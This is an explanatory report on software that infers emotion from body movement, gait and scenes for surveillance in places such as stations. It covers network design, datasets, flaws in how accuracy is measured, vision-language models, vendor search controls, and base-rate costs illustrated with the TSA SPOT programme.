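The network keeps a short list of numbers for each joint, initially its coordinates or speed. In each layer, it replaces the elbow's numbers with a mix of its own and those of the neighbouring shoulder and wrist. If the elbow, shoulder and wrist are moving at 0.8, 0.2 and 1.7 metres per second, a plain average gives the elbow a new value of 0.9, which now reflects the movement of the whole arm. The layer then mixes each joint's numbers with those from the frames just before and after.

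*Model-based gait recognition using graph network on very large population database* (2021) uses the standard form of the mixing rule:

new *X* = σ( *D*^(−½) (*A* + *I*) *D*^(−½) *X W* )

*X* is a table with one row of numbers per joint. *A* records which joints a bone connects, and *I* links each joint to itself so that it keeps some of its own information. *D* counts each joint's links and is used to stop well-connected joints from dominating. *W* holds the weights learned in training, and σ is a function that lets the network represent more than weighted sums. That work used the rule to identify people by their walk, so the same design can identify people or label their emotions.

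One layer connects only neighbouring joints, so it cannot directly link a hand to the opposite foot, seven or eight links away, although the two swing together in normal walking. *MSA-GCN* (2022) addressed this by analysing the skeleton at several scales and combining the results. Lu and colleagues find that networks working directly from the skeleton have been the main approach to gait since 2020, though many systems still add hand-designed features, particularly when data is scarce.

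### From scores to an alarm

The last layer of such a network produces one raw score per category. Suppose the woman's walk gets 2.1 for angry, 0.5 for neutral, 0.3 for happy and −1.0 for sad. A function called softmax turns these into numbers that add up to 1, by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

angry: 8.17 ÷ 11.53 = 0.71, neutral: 0.14, happy: 0.12, sad: 0.03

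During training, the software compares these numbers with the label attached to the clip. The usual penalty, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that label. If the label is "angry", the penalty is −ln 0.71, or about 0.34. If the label is "happy", it is −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. The software then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this many times over all the clips, so the network learns to reproduce the labels, whatever they were based on.

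The four numbers must add up to 1, so the network cannot output "none of these" for a passenger who is disgusted or concentrating, or for a skeleton that the tracker has assembled from two different people.

Randhavane and colleagues also converted their probabilities into valence and arousal, using weights calculated from how observers had rated the walks:

valence = 0.67 × happy − 0.04 × angry − 0.74 × sad
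arousal = −0.35 × happy + 0.86 × angry − 0.37 × sad

For the woman, this gives a valence of about 0.03 and an arousal of about 0.56. The formula therefore describes someone classified as probably angry as neither pleased nor displeased, although anger is usually classed as unpleasant. Happiness lowers arousal in the formula because observers often rated calm walks as happy. The valence numbers rest on the same observers' impressions as the label "angry", though they can look more objective.

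An operator or seller then sets an alarm threshold. A threshold of 0.70 would trigger an alarm for the woman, but 0.75 would not. Lowering the threshold catches more people who are in the target state but also flags more people who are not.

A system that works on live video also has to decide how often to assign a label. In *A System for Real-Time Emotion Recognition in Smart Cities*, Andreoletti, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) divided depth-camera recordings of six actors' movements into two-second windows that overlapped by half. Each window got one of two labels, negative or not negative, because the researchers considered finer distinctions too difficult to make from the body. One intended use was noticing early that someone in a public place was "dangerously getting angry".

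A woman who takes 16 seconds to cross a 20-metre concourse would pass through about 15 such windows. If any one of them could trigger an alarm, she would have about 15 chances of setting off a false one. Andreoletti and colleagues therefore added a rule that discards isolated changes of label, which delays detection because the software has to wait for more evidence. They allowed up to six seconds to detect a change, during which she would walk more than seven metres.

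### Adding the scene

The table tennis viewers in the previous section knew that a rally had just ended, but skeleton data does not include that kind of context, so some systems also analyse the surroundings. *Affective Video Content Analysis* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a survey mainly about emotion in films and online video, gives the example of a mother whose expression looks like fear when the picture shows only her. When the picture also shows a firefighter rescuing a child from a flood, surprise seems more likely.

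Software can combine body and scene in two basic ways. In early fusion, it merges the measurements of both, and a single classifier chooses a label. In late fusion, separate classifiers score the body and the scene, and the software combines their scores. If the body classifier gives the woman 0.71 for anger and the scene classifier gives a cheerful crowd 0.10, the plain average is about 0.41, too low to trigger the alarm. The software can also give the two scores different weights. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) combined facial expression and context in one general model, and the model's predictions improved when the prompt took account of how salient the expression was.

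Context can also mislead the software. The scene score is the same for everyone in view, so if the system associates demonstrations with anger, it raises the anger score of every person there, including those standing calmly at the edge.

### Asking a general model about the picture

A vision-language model can label emotion without first extracting a skeleton. It divides an image into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and processes these together with a written question. It answers in words, without any training specific to emotion. Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini, Llama and Gemma models on photographs in *Anatomy of a Feeling*. They compared a simple question about emotion with a longer prompt that explained bodily expression and asked for a label, a description and a list of the body parts involved.

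The longer prompt mattered most when software had covered the faces. On photographs of people in natural settings, covering the faces lowered Gemini's score, which combines sensitivity and precision, from 31 to 17 with the simple prompt. With the longer prompt, the score with faces covered was 32. The researchers also found that a Llama model still gave the most weight to image patches in the face region when a mask covered the face.

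With the longer prompt, the model also had to describe internal sensations that the picture does not show. For a snowboarding photograph, it described a pounding heart. An operator might mistake such a description for an observation, but the model made it up to fit the label.

Scale is a problem here too. Saim and colleagues resized pictures to 560 by 560 pixels for their analysis of the Llama model, which divides each picture into 1,600 patches. If software resized a whole frame from the concourse camera, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, to those dimensions, the woman would cover about six patches and her face would be four pixels wide. Cropping the picture around each person first avoids this but removes most of the scene.

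Video adds a further difficulty, because sampling frames can hide movement. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026), a paper on facial expressions, gave its models sixteen equally spaced frames from each clip. That may be enough for a short clip of a face. But sixteen frames spread over the woman's 16-second walk would be one a second, and if her arms complete a full swing every second, they would appear in the same position in every frame.

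The label can also depend on how someone prompts the model and reads its answer. One model in that study returned no usable prediction for 7 of 11,697 videos, and a version trained for the task returned none for 31. Researchers can count these as errors, but an alarm system needs a rule for missing answers. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen (2026) examined a benchmark in which models rate generated faces on 40 emotions. The prompt required exactly 25 emotions per face. Hallmen argues that reading the ratings from the models' written answers makes the models look worse than they are.

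### What the models are asked to find

Researchers working on surveillance footage usually try to detect abnormal events and seldom ask about emotion directly, but their definition of "abnormal" can include emotion. *MoG-VLM* (2026) uses one model to describe frames in words and a second, text-only model to classify each description as normal or anomalous. Its instructions list fire, falls and car crashes, but also "threatening behavior", "panic" and "inappropriate running". Because the text model never receives the image, it has to judge from the description alone whether, for example, a woman running towards the barriers is running inappropriately.

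*MoG-VLM* uses the same instructions for streets, campuses and traffic cameras, and presents not having to adapt them to each place as an advantage. However, *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026) notes that running may be normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area. Instructions for a station would at least need to mention that people run for trains.

*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025), from the Dutch National Policelab AI and a partner laboratory, also converts video into text, then scores how well each possible label follows from the description. The small models tested struggled when spatial information was noisy or when the video obscured people's identities. They coped with simple events that stood out clearly in the picture, but emotions in a crowd are rarely that simple or easy to see.

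Computing demands also shape these systems. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (2026) notes that running a vision-language model on every camera is slow and uses a lot of memory. Its system runs a lightweight detector all the time and uses the large model only to explain events the detector has flagged, so any bias in the large model doesn't affect who is flagged. But the large model never examines people the detector doesn't flag, such as someone standing quietly in distress.

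### When the query needs no model of its own

Camera companies now sell this kind of plain-language control. Verkada, an American security camera maker, lets customers write alerts in ordinary sentences. In February 2026, the company launched a feature that detects behaviour such as loitering and automatically plays spoken warnings written by a language model. A prototype described in Biometric Update's *Milestone unveils its vision language model hackathon winner and 2026 goals* answers questions about live feeds from city cameras. These tools mostly search for objects and flag behaviour, and their makers do not present them as emotion recognition.

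*Free-text search* (2026), a white paper from the Swedish camera maker Axis, describes software that searches footage for images matching an operator's words. The camera picks one cropped still image for each moving object, and a model converts it into a list of numbers. The same kind of model converts the operator's words into another list, and the software ranks the images by how closely the two lists match. The system has difficulty recognizing actions such as running or falling from a single still image. Axis also advises against emotional descriptions such as "angry-looking man" because they suit the model poorly.

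Axis blocks searches for emotion words such as "angry", along with ethnic terms and labels such as "criminal". It also logs every search so that administrators can check for misuse. Verkada bars "subjective descriptions" and keeps logs too, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada AI-powered search*. These precautions are sensible, but they apply to the wording of a request, and an operator can describe a clenched fist or a slumped back without naming an emotion. An organisation that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers has no such filter unless it builds one.

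Before these models existed, someone who wanted a camera to detect anger had to collect examples of anger, have people label them, and train and test a system on them. That took money and time, but it produced an error rate and a definition of anger that others could inspect, even if both were poor. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union points out that users no longer have to choose from a menu of trained categories and can ask for an alert "if someone is behaving suspiciously". He also stresses that the models remain unreliable.

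Security Sales & Integration's *How Vision System AIs Are Shifting from Classification to Understanding* notes that a shop, a warehouse and a school district can use the same hardware and change only the written instructions. Changing the system's purpose, which once required a new product, may therefore take only a new sentence. A security manager with no training in how people express emotion may write that sentence, usually without any test of how often the system gives the wrong answer on that camera.

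## How accurate are these systems, and how is that measured?

Published scores for software that recognises emotion from the body range from below 30% to 99.99%. Better software explains only part of that range, and much of the rest depends on which recordings the researchers used, how they separated training and test material, and what they counted as a success. Nearly all of these scores are for systems that label the emotion in a skeleton, a photograph or a short clip. None comes from a station's own cameras, and none measures how well a product detects falls or fights.

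### What the software learns from

Training and testing both require labelled recordings, and a collection of these is a dataset. The table compares nine datasets. Lu and colleagues describe most of them, and Randhavane and colleagues made EWalk. *iMiGUE-3K* (2026), a paper on very small gestures, describes BoLD. A 2026 competition uses DIEM-A, and Nishida and Ishiguro describe their entry in *Orthogonal Ensembles and Tested Explanations for Performer-Independent Body-Motion Emotion Recognition* (2026).

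| Dataset | Who moved | What brought the emotion about | Source of the label | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BML (4,080 recordings) | 30 amateur actors | Acting four emotions | The actor's instructions | Motion capture |
| Emilya (8,206) | 11 actors | Acting eight states during everyday actions | The actor's instructions | Sensors worn on the body |
| Kinematic Dataset of Actors (1,402) | 22 actors | Acting out 70 short scenarios | The scenario | Motion capture |
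| DIEM-A (9,936) | 92 Japanese and Taiwanese performers | Acting 12 emotions | The actor's instructions | Motion capture |
| EMOGAIT (1,440) | 60 students | Watching film clips before walking | One of four emotions per walk | Ordinary cameras |
| E-Gait (2,177) | People in motion-capture collections | Mostly ordinary walking and running | Ten observers | Motion capture |
| EWalk (1,136 new walks) | 24 people on a campus | Imagining an emotion while walking | At least ten online observers | Ordinary camera |
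| BoLD (9,876 clips) | People in films and reality television | Whatever the scene involved | Viewers | Film and television footage |
| EMOTIC (34,320 people) | People in everyday photographs | Whatever was happening | Viewers | Photographs |

In acted datasets, the label is the emotion the actor was given to play, so it is correct by definition. In the Kinematic Dataset, an actor plays a sad scenario on a stage one metre square, and the recording is labelled as sadness however the performance turned out, so software trained on it learns how actors play sadness.

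EMOGAIT probably comes closest to recording real feelings, because the students walked back and forth after watching emotional films, contributing 24 walks each on average. But if the labels simply follow the films, a student who was bored by the sad clip is still labeled sad.

E-Gait is the most widely used dataset of walks, but published descriptions of it conflict. Lu and colleagues say that ten people labelled each walk and the majority label was used, while Lyu and colleagues attribute the labels to "domain experts". The two papers also differ on the source of the smaller part of the dataset, 342 walks. Lu and colleagues trace these to older motion-capture collections, but Lyu and colleagues say that the dataset's makers recorded people walking while thinking of different emotions. The larger part includes jogging and running, so some labels record what observers thought a runner was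 feeling.

The EWalk labels come from 688 people, recruited online by Randhavane and colleagues, who rated each walk on a five-point scale for happy, angry, sad and neutral without seeing the walker's face in the videos. A walk received a label if its average rating for that label passed 3.5, and the researchers left walks with more than one label out of training. A walk averaging 3.6 for angry and 3.7 for happy would be excluded, although angry and happy walks are among the hardest to tell apart. Excluding such walks makes the training data cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than real use, because a system in a station would have to classify ambiguous passengers too.

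BoLD and EMOTIC show people in a much wider range of places, but their labels also record what viewers perceived. Lu and colleagues describe one dataset, the MPI Emotional Body Expression Database, in which both the eight performers and a group of observers labelled the recordings, so researchers can check how often the two groups disagree. The performers sat on stools throughout, so the dataset can't be used to test emotion recognition from walking.

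### Familiar people and strangers

A fair test uses recordings that were not part of the software's training data. The simplest method is a random split, in which researchers set aside, say, one in ten recordings at random for the test. But the same people then appear in both the training and test recordings.

Suppose a program classifies a walk by finding the training walk closest to it in speed and copying that walk's label. Anna walks at 1.0 metres per second when calm and 1.1 when angry. Ben walks at 1.3 when calm and 1.4 when angry. Alvarez and colleagues measured the same 0.1 difference between calm and angry walks. Anna and Ben each record ten walks in each mood, at almost the same speed every time. After a random split into training and test sets, nearly every test walk has several near-copies in the training set, and the program labels them all correctly.

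The program is then tested on Cara, who walks at 1.12 when calm and 1.22 when angry. It gets both wrong, because her calm walk is closest in speed to Anna's angry one and her angry walk is closest to Ben's calm one. Its perfect score depended on already having data on how fast Anna and Ben walk.

Real systems use far more than speed, but they face the same problem. Randhavane and colleagues used 1,136 walks from 24 people, about 47 each, and randomly set aside one tenth for testing. For each test walk, the training set contained, on average, about 41 other walks by the same person. Their 80% accuracy mostly describes performance on people the system had already seen. Lyu and colleagues also used a nine-to-one split and do not mention separating the training and test sets by walker.

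A stricter design leaves out whole people. The researchers train on everyone except one person or group, test on those they left out, and repeat this until everyone has had a turn. Lu and colleagues list two older studies that report both kinds of test:

- Kapur and colleagues recorded 500 movements by five people. Their best accuracy was 91.8% when recordings of the same people could fall on both sides, and 84.6% when they left each person out in turn.
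- Piana and colleagues used motion capture of 12 people. Their mean accuracy was 62% on held-out data and 54% when they left out whole people. With a depth camera it fell from 69% to 62%.

The drops of seven or eight points may look modest, but the samples of five and twelve people are too small to show what happens with larger groups. The spread in Piana's results is more worrying. It was 25 points either side of the mean on held-out data and 29 points when the test left out whole people. The mean in the second test was 54%, but that average doesn't show how accurate the system is for a particular person. It could be right about some people more than 80% of the time and about others only a quarter of the time.

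Some methods do well on people they were not trained on. In the same list, Bernhardt and colleagues reached a sensitivity of 81% on BML when testing on people left out of training. Crenn and colleagues reached only 57% on that dataset with a different method and a more lenient test. Bernhardt's method included a correction for each person's habits of movement. This makes sense given how much people differ, but it normally requires other recordings of the same person, which a station camera rarely has.

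### When the dataset changes

An even stricter method is to train a system on some datasets and test it on one that other people recorded elsewhere with other equipment. This resembles installing a finished product in a station, because the system was not trained on footage from the station's camera.

Lu and colleagues warn that performance can fall sharply when camera angle, movement style or skeleton quality changes. Their tables show that scores can also vary widely between datasets without such a change. The method by Crenn and colleagues scored 57% on BML, 78% on a second dataset and 93% on a third, even though each time it was trained and tested on the same dataset and so was never tested on unfamiliar equipment. With that much variation, a buyer can't tell from one published figure how well a method will work with a new camera.

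Randhavane and colleagues also ran six earlier methods on their pooled collection of 1,384 walks, which combines EWalk with older datasets. The methods scored between 31% and 66%. The lowest-scoring one, by Venture and colleagues, had reached 69% on its own dataset of four actors, according to Lu and colleagues. Happy walks made up 32% of the pooled collection, so a program that always answered "happy" would have scored slightly higher than that method. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods, because Randhavane's group was promoting a new one and had no particular reason to get the best results from the others. At least one of them was also built for a broader range of actions, such as knocking, but the differences are still large.

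Software can also learn to recognise the dataset instead of the emotion. In the larger part of E-Gait, the rarest emotion accounts for 79 of 1,835 walks, or about 4%. In the smaller part, the same emotion accounts for 119 of 342, or 35%. The smaller part's clips are also shorter, so researchers pad them by repeating the last frame. A network could use the frozen ending as a sign that this emotion is about eight times more likely, without examining the walk. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by making their network ignore the padding.

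Nishida and Ishiguro found a similar clue in DIEM-A. Using a group of measurements concerning contact, they could infer whether a performer was from Japan or Taiwan about 70% of the time, when always choosing the larger group would be right 54% of the time. Adding these measurements slightly lowered the system's emotion score on people it had not seen. They may have helped with performers it had seen, which would raise its score under a random split.

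### What a percentage leaves out

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it means little unless you know the score from guessing. With four equally common emotions, random guessing is right about 25% of the time. But in the E-Gait dataset, one emotion accounts for 1,160 of the 2,177 walks, so a program that always named that emotion would be 53% accurate.

The problem is worse on a station concourse. The hypothetical system that scanned 1,000 passengers, 20 of them angry, raised 49 false alarms and missed five angry people. It was right about the other 946, an accuracy of 94.6%. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about the 980 who were not angry, an accuracy of 98%.

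Small test sets make rankings unreliable. Lyu and colleagues report 89.91% on E-Gait, and the best system in their comparison scores 90.37%. One tenth of E-Gait is about 218 walks. On a test of that size, 196 right answers give 89.91% and 197 give 90.37%, a difference of one walk. The survey by Lu and colleagues lists the 90.37% system at 88.94%, with a different test design, and the survey's top score on E-Gait is 93.51%.

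The score of 99.99% comes from a study of the Kinematic Dataset by Oğuz and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues list alongside a graph network that scored 65% on the same data. The dataset has 1,402 recordings, so a single error in a test on all of them would give an accuracy of 99.93%. The researchers must therefore have averaged several runs or counted pieces smaller than a recording, such as short stretches of movement. If they counted pieces and shuffled them before the split, neighbouring pieces of one performance could have ended up in both the training and test data. Either way, the figure is very weak evidence of how the system would do with a new actor.

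An average can also hide poor accuracy on the group that matters most. When Lyu and colleagues trained their network only on the larger part of E-Gait, it scored 89.67% overall but did poorly on neutral walks, which were a minority in that part of the data. In a station, most passengers are probably closer to neutral than to any of the other three labels.

Researchers often report an F1 score to deal with unequal groups. It combines sensitivity and precision for one emotion:

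F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the invented system, that is 30 ÷ (30 + 49 + 5), or 36%, much lower than 94.6%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one, but it still depends on the mix of people in the test. On the evening of the cancelled trains, when 200 of the 1,000 passengers are angry, the same system's F1 score for anger rises to 77%.

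In the Montepare experiment, which Xu and colleagues summarise, human observers correctly identified emotions from people's walks between 56% and 94% of the time, depending on the emotion. Software that scored 80% on those walks would be about as accurate as the observers. Where observers supplied the labels, as in EWalk, the score only measures agreement with the average viewer.

### The best recent scores

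The table shows some of the most useful results from 2025 and 2026. The tests used different material, numbers of emotions and types of score. The results come from Nishida and Ishiguro, Lyu and colleagues, Saim and colleagues, and two further papers. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests seven vision-language models on MIME, a set of 2,000 clips from films and social media. *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (Abbas, Umair and Hameed, 2026) describes a system, trained on EMOTIC, that analyses the body and the scene separately before combining them.

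| Test material | Emotions | Score from guessing | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIEM-A, acted movement by people new to the system | 12 | 8% | 37% macro-F1 |
| E-Gait, walks, people not known to be new | 4 | 25%, or 53% by always naming the commonest | 90% accuracy |
| MIME, no sound, faces heavily degraded | 7 | About 14% | 50% accuracy |
| MIME, no sound, facial detail degraded | 7 | About 14% | 41% accuracy |
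| Posed photographs, faces masked | 7 | At most 14% | 53% macro-F1 |
| HECO, people in natural settings, faces masked | 7 | At most 14% | 32% macro-F1 |
| EMOTIC photographs, faces masked | 7 | At most 14% | 26% macro-F1 |
| EMOTIC, body and scene | 26, several per person | Varies by emotion | 35% mean average precision |

The DIEM-A result is the most informative about recognising emotion from the body alone. The software received only the movement of a skeleton, with no face, voice or surroundings. The organisers tested entries on 18 performers who were not in the training data, and kept their labels secret. Nishida and Ishiguro's entry scored 37.23% and won the competition's award for best performance. In their own tests, a standard graph network scored about 26%.

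They reached this result by averaging the raw scores of eleven models. Their best single model reached 30%. The models tended to make mistakes on different clips, so averaging often cancelled out one model's error. Many changes that sound promising, including several ways of training a more elaborate model, made no difference or lowered the score.

A score of 37% is more than four times what guessing would get, so the movements contain information about the acted emotion. The system was still wrong most of the time, even though trained performers were trying to show an emotion. Scores for individual performers differed by a factor of about four. The system tended to mistake jealousy for contempt, and guilt for sadness or shame. Nobody has measured how well people do on this task, so it is unclear how many of the errors come from the software and how many from the movements themselves, since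 some of these emotions may look alike. Nishida and Ishiguro call their system a research probe and say that its score is far too low for practical use.

The task is harder than most because it involves telling apart twelve emotions, several of them similar, rather than four. This explains part of the gap between 37% and E-Gait's 90%. Older systems tested on unseen people and a handful of acted emotions mostly scored between 54% and 85%, according to the lists by Lu and colleagues. A system that only had to separate anger from everything else would also score higher, although its false alarms would matter more.

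### General models on faces, bodies and scenes

Vision-language models have improved quickly at many tasks, but those that researchers have tested still struggle to recognise emotion without a clear face. Gemini 3.1 Flash, the best of the seven models tested, had an F1 score of 47% on all of MIME. Even with sound and an intact face, the best accuracy was 51%. Several of the seven were small, cheap versions, and none was among the strongest models available in late 2026, so better results may already be possible.

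MIME is also a slightly odd test of how much accuracy a model loses when the face is obscured. Without sound, the best accuracy was 50% when the faces were heavily degraded, but only 41% when just the facial details were. Degrading the face more should not help, but each condition seems to have its own set of clips, so one set may simply have been harder. Three small OpenAI models scored 23% to 27% on clips with picture and sound, but 44% to 50% on clips with sound only. Either the sound-only clips were easier, or adding the picture made the models less accurate. CCTV often has no sound, so the models would lose any information they get from voices.

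Jia and colleagues also asked the models to describe the face, body, scene and sound before naming an emotion, and had these descriptions scored out of ten. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 6.7 for describing what was there and 5.3 for inferring emotion from it, and the other six models also scored lower on inference. This fits the distinction between claims about movement and claims about feelings. However, Qwen3.5-Plus did the scoring, including for its own answers. Three human experts checked 173 answers and largely agreed with its scores.

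Saim and colleagues come closest to directly comparing accuracy in the laboratory and in ordinary life. With the faces masked and the longer prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 53% on people who had posed in a laboratory, 32% on people in natural settings in the HECO dataset, and 26% on EMOTIC. The last figure depends partly on how the researchers merged EMOTIC's 26 categories into seven. Viewers of everyday photographs may also disagree more about the right label, which would lower any system's score. Even so, software would probably show a similar drop when moved from a laboratory to a public place such as a station.

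Systems trained specifically to recognise emotions still outperform general-purpose models on some tests. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of four widely studied emotion tasks, finds that commercial general-purpose models consistently score below small specialised ones on conventional datasets. The general-purpose models do better on newer benchmarks designed for language models. In a preliminary trial, Nishida and Ishiguro gave a general-purpose model drawings that showed only moving skeletons, and it ranked the correct emotion last of twelve.

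Abbas and colleagues report a mean average precision of 34.52% on EMOTIC, where one person can have several labels at once, such as excitement and confidence. For each of the 26 labels, the system ranks everyone in the test photographs by how well the label seems to fit. Average precision is high if the people who carry the label are near the top of the list, and the reported score is the mean across all labels. A random ranking would score roughly the share of people who carry each label, which can be very low for a rare emotion. The researchers tried several ways of correcting for misleading scenes and rare labels, but none improved the result. Most of the remaining errors involved rare or subtle emotions, which also had the fewest training examples.

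### What is missing between the laboratory and the station

Lu and colleagues call for recordings from workplaces, classrooms and public spaces, because most existing ones come from laboratories. They also note a lack of datasets that show several people at once. The usual test clip shows one person's whole body. In EWalk, people started seven metres from a fixed camera and walked towards it, and the researchers cropped each video to a single walk cycle. Analysing footage from a concourse would first require finding the walk cycle in a ceiling camera's picture, where other passengers may block the view.

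Test clips also show one of the emotions on the list. DIEM-A has 666 training clips for each of its 12 emotions and none of people who show no emotion. A high score on such a set shows that a system can choose between emotions when one is present, but not that it can tell when none is present, which is the more common decision in a station.

Some studies have used people who were not acting. Lu and colleagues describe work on people playing Nintendo sports games, whose movements were a by-product of play. In one study, Savva and colleagues found that software matched the accuracy of human raters. This counts in the technology's favour, since nobody told the players what to express. But the software had the advantage of a known setting, a game, and accuracy was again measured against observers' judgments.

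Results are mixed when researchers use film clips to induce emotions. On EMOGAIT, three graph networks scored between 87% and 92% on four emotions. In another study, 59 students watched films and then walked past a depth camera, and the scores ranged from 52% to 81% depending on the method and the comparison. Films are a reasonable way to produce a feeling, but the students walked a set path in a quiet room straight afterwards. A passenger who has just missed a train may be angry for a different reason, show it differently, and be carrying a suitcase.

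### What a field test would need

A useful field test would use the station's own cameras and ordinary passengers. To test a claim that a system can find angry people, the testers would fix the alarm threshold in advance and hide the alarms from staff, because a guard who responds to an alarm can change how the person feels. Interviewers near the barriers would ask passengers about their feelings before the mood passed. They should not know whom the system had flagged, as that could influence how they asked.

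The main obstacle is the number of interviews needed. In the invented example, finding the precision only requires interviewing the 64 flagged passengers. Sensitivity also depends on the five angry people the system missed, who are among the 936 passengers it did not flag. Interviewers who stopped 100 of those 936 at random would find, on average, about 0.5 angry people.

Interviewing all 1,000 passengers would still leave a lot of uncertainty. Catching 15 of 20 angry people gives a sensitivity of 75%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. With 10,000 interviews and 200 angry passengers, the range would narrow to about 69% to 81%. Testing at an hour when more people are angry would require fewer interviews, but the measured precision would be too high for a normal day, so the testers would have to recalculate it for the usual base rate.

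Angry people may also be less willing to talk to an interviewer. If half of them refuse and only a tenth of the others do, interviewers will reach about 7 or 8 angry people and 44 others in the flagged group. Precision would then appear to be about 15% when it is actually 23%. Interviewers could record refusals, and a very short questionnaire might reduce them. People can also misreport their feelings, but asking them at least provides evidence that doesn't depend on how they look.

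Finally, the testers would have to repeat the test at stations the developer had not used for training or for setting the threshold, and publish separate results for different groups of passengers. Good results from one week at one station could reflect its lighting, its camera height or the habits of its regular commuters.

Testing behaviour detection is much easier. Reviewers can watch a day's recordings and count the falls, including those the software missed, without interviewing anybody. But falls are rare, so a test might need people to fall on purpose to include enough of them. The results would then depend on whether staged falls look like real ones.

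## What do errors cost when a whole crowd is scanned?

A field test would give a buyer two figures, the system's sensitivity and its false positive rate. The harm from errors also depends on the size of the crowd and on what staff do when an alarm goes off. The invented system in the first section scanned 1,000 people, of whom 20 were angry. A busy station has far more passengers, and the states that worry police most, such as planning an attack, are far rarer than anger.

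### A rare state in a large crowd

The numbers in this example are also invented. A station has 100,000 passengers a day, and 10 of them are in the state the operator is looking for. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

- It flags 9 of the 10 people and misses one.
- It also flags 5% of the other 99,990, which is about 5,000 people.
- Precision is 9 ÷ (9 + 5,000), or about 0.18%.

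About one alarm in 556 is right. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since a system that caught all 10 people would still have a precision of 0.2%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more. The table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.18% | 555 |
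| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% | 11 |
| 0.009% | 9 | 50% | 1 |

For half the alarms to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about one person in 11,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, testers would need to scan about 33,000 passengers who were not in the state without a single false alarm.

### When is it worth acting on an alarm?

Low precision doesn't always make an alarm useless. Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) proposes a rule for it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the terms. For alarms, B is the net benefit of acting on a true alarm, compared with not acting. C is the net harm of acting on a false alarm, compared with leaving that person alone.

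If a share *p* of alarms is right, acting on an average alarm gains *p* × B and loses (1 − *p*) × C. Acting therefore pays only if

*p* > C ÷ (B + C)

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, at a precision of 0.18%, the benefit of acting on a correct flag (B) would have to be about 555 times the harm of acting on a false one (C) for acting on flags to be worthwhile.

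Suppose each alarm sends a member of staff to ask a passenger whether she is all right. If a needless conversation takes three minutes, 555 of them take about 28 hours. If the one justified conversation has a reasonable chance of preventing a suicide, most people would probably think that time was well spent.

A police stop is a much greater burden. At 13 minutes each, the average for searches in the US airport programme discussed below, 555 needless stops would take 120 hours. The people stopped may also miss their trains, feel frightened, or have officers go through their bags in front of other commuters.

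The benefit may also be smaller. Podoletz (2022), in *We have to talk about emotional AI and crime*, notes that crime predictions can only give risks, not certainties. If the system looks for anger, and one angry passenger in 100 would go on to attack someone, only one alarm in about 56,000 would involve a future attacker.

The same method can score a whole day of alarms as the number of hits minus C ÷ B times the number of false alarms. If B is 5,000 times C for a welfare check, the score is 9 − 1 = 8, so the checks are worthwhile. If B is 50 times C for a police stop, the score is 9 − 100 = −91, a net harm equal to missing 91 people a day who needed attention.

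Even when the aim is to prevent a bombing, B includes only what the stop adds to existing precautions, and it shrinks if officers usually arrive too late. The rule may therefore justify fewer stops than the harm of a bombing suggests. Alarms are also useful only up to a certain value of B. About one in 95,000 of the passengers the system does not flag is in the state, so if B were more than 95,000 times C, it would be worth stopping every unflagged passenger too, and staff would not need the system.

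### Officers watching for fear

SPOT, the US airport programme mentioned in the first section, provides evidence from real screening. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran it using human officers rather than emotion recognition software. Officers watched passengers at checkpoints and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. They searched passengers with enough points while chatting to them and looking for further signs. If a passenger's score rose high enough, or the search turned up something like a forged document, the officers called the police.

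*Aviation Security* (2013), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers about 61,000 of these searches at 49 airports over two years. Officers referred about 8,700 passengers to the police, who arrested 365. The other 99.4% of the people searched were not arrested. At 13 minutes each, the searches took about 13,000 hours, or 36 hours for each arrest.

The programme was looking for people who intended to harm aviation, but the recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency, so even the arrests can't be counted as correct detections. Air marshals forwarded 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA officials rarely, if ever, learned the results, so nobody knows how many of the 61,000 were dangerous.

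TSA's parent department defended the programme with a 2011 study, which concluded that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition of high risk. A system can do that much better than random selection and still raise mostly false alarms. The invented station system is 18 times better than random selection, and more than 99.8% of its alarms are false.

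The real advantage may also have been smaller. Officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. Those passengers also started with few or no points, while passengers picked for their behaviour had already reached the threshold for a search and so needed fewer additional points to be referred to the police. No passenger could be arrested without a referral.

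GAO also found that officers applied the signs very differently. Some made no referrals and others made up to 26 for every 160 hours worked. Of 25 officers interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret certain behaviours differently.

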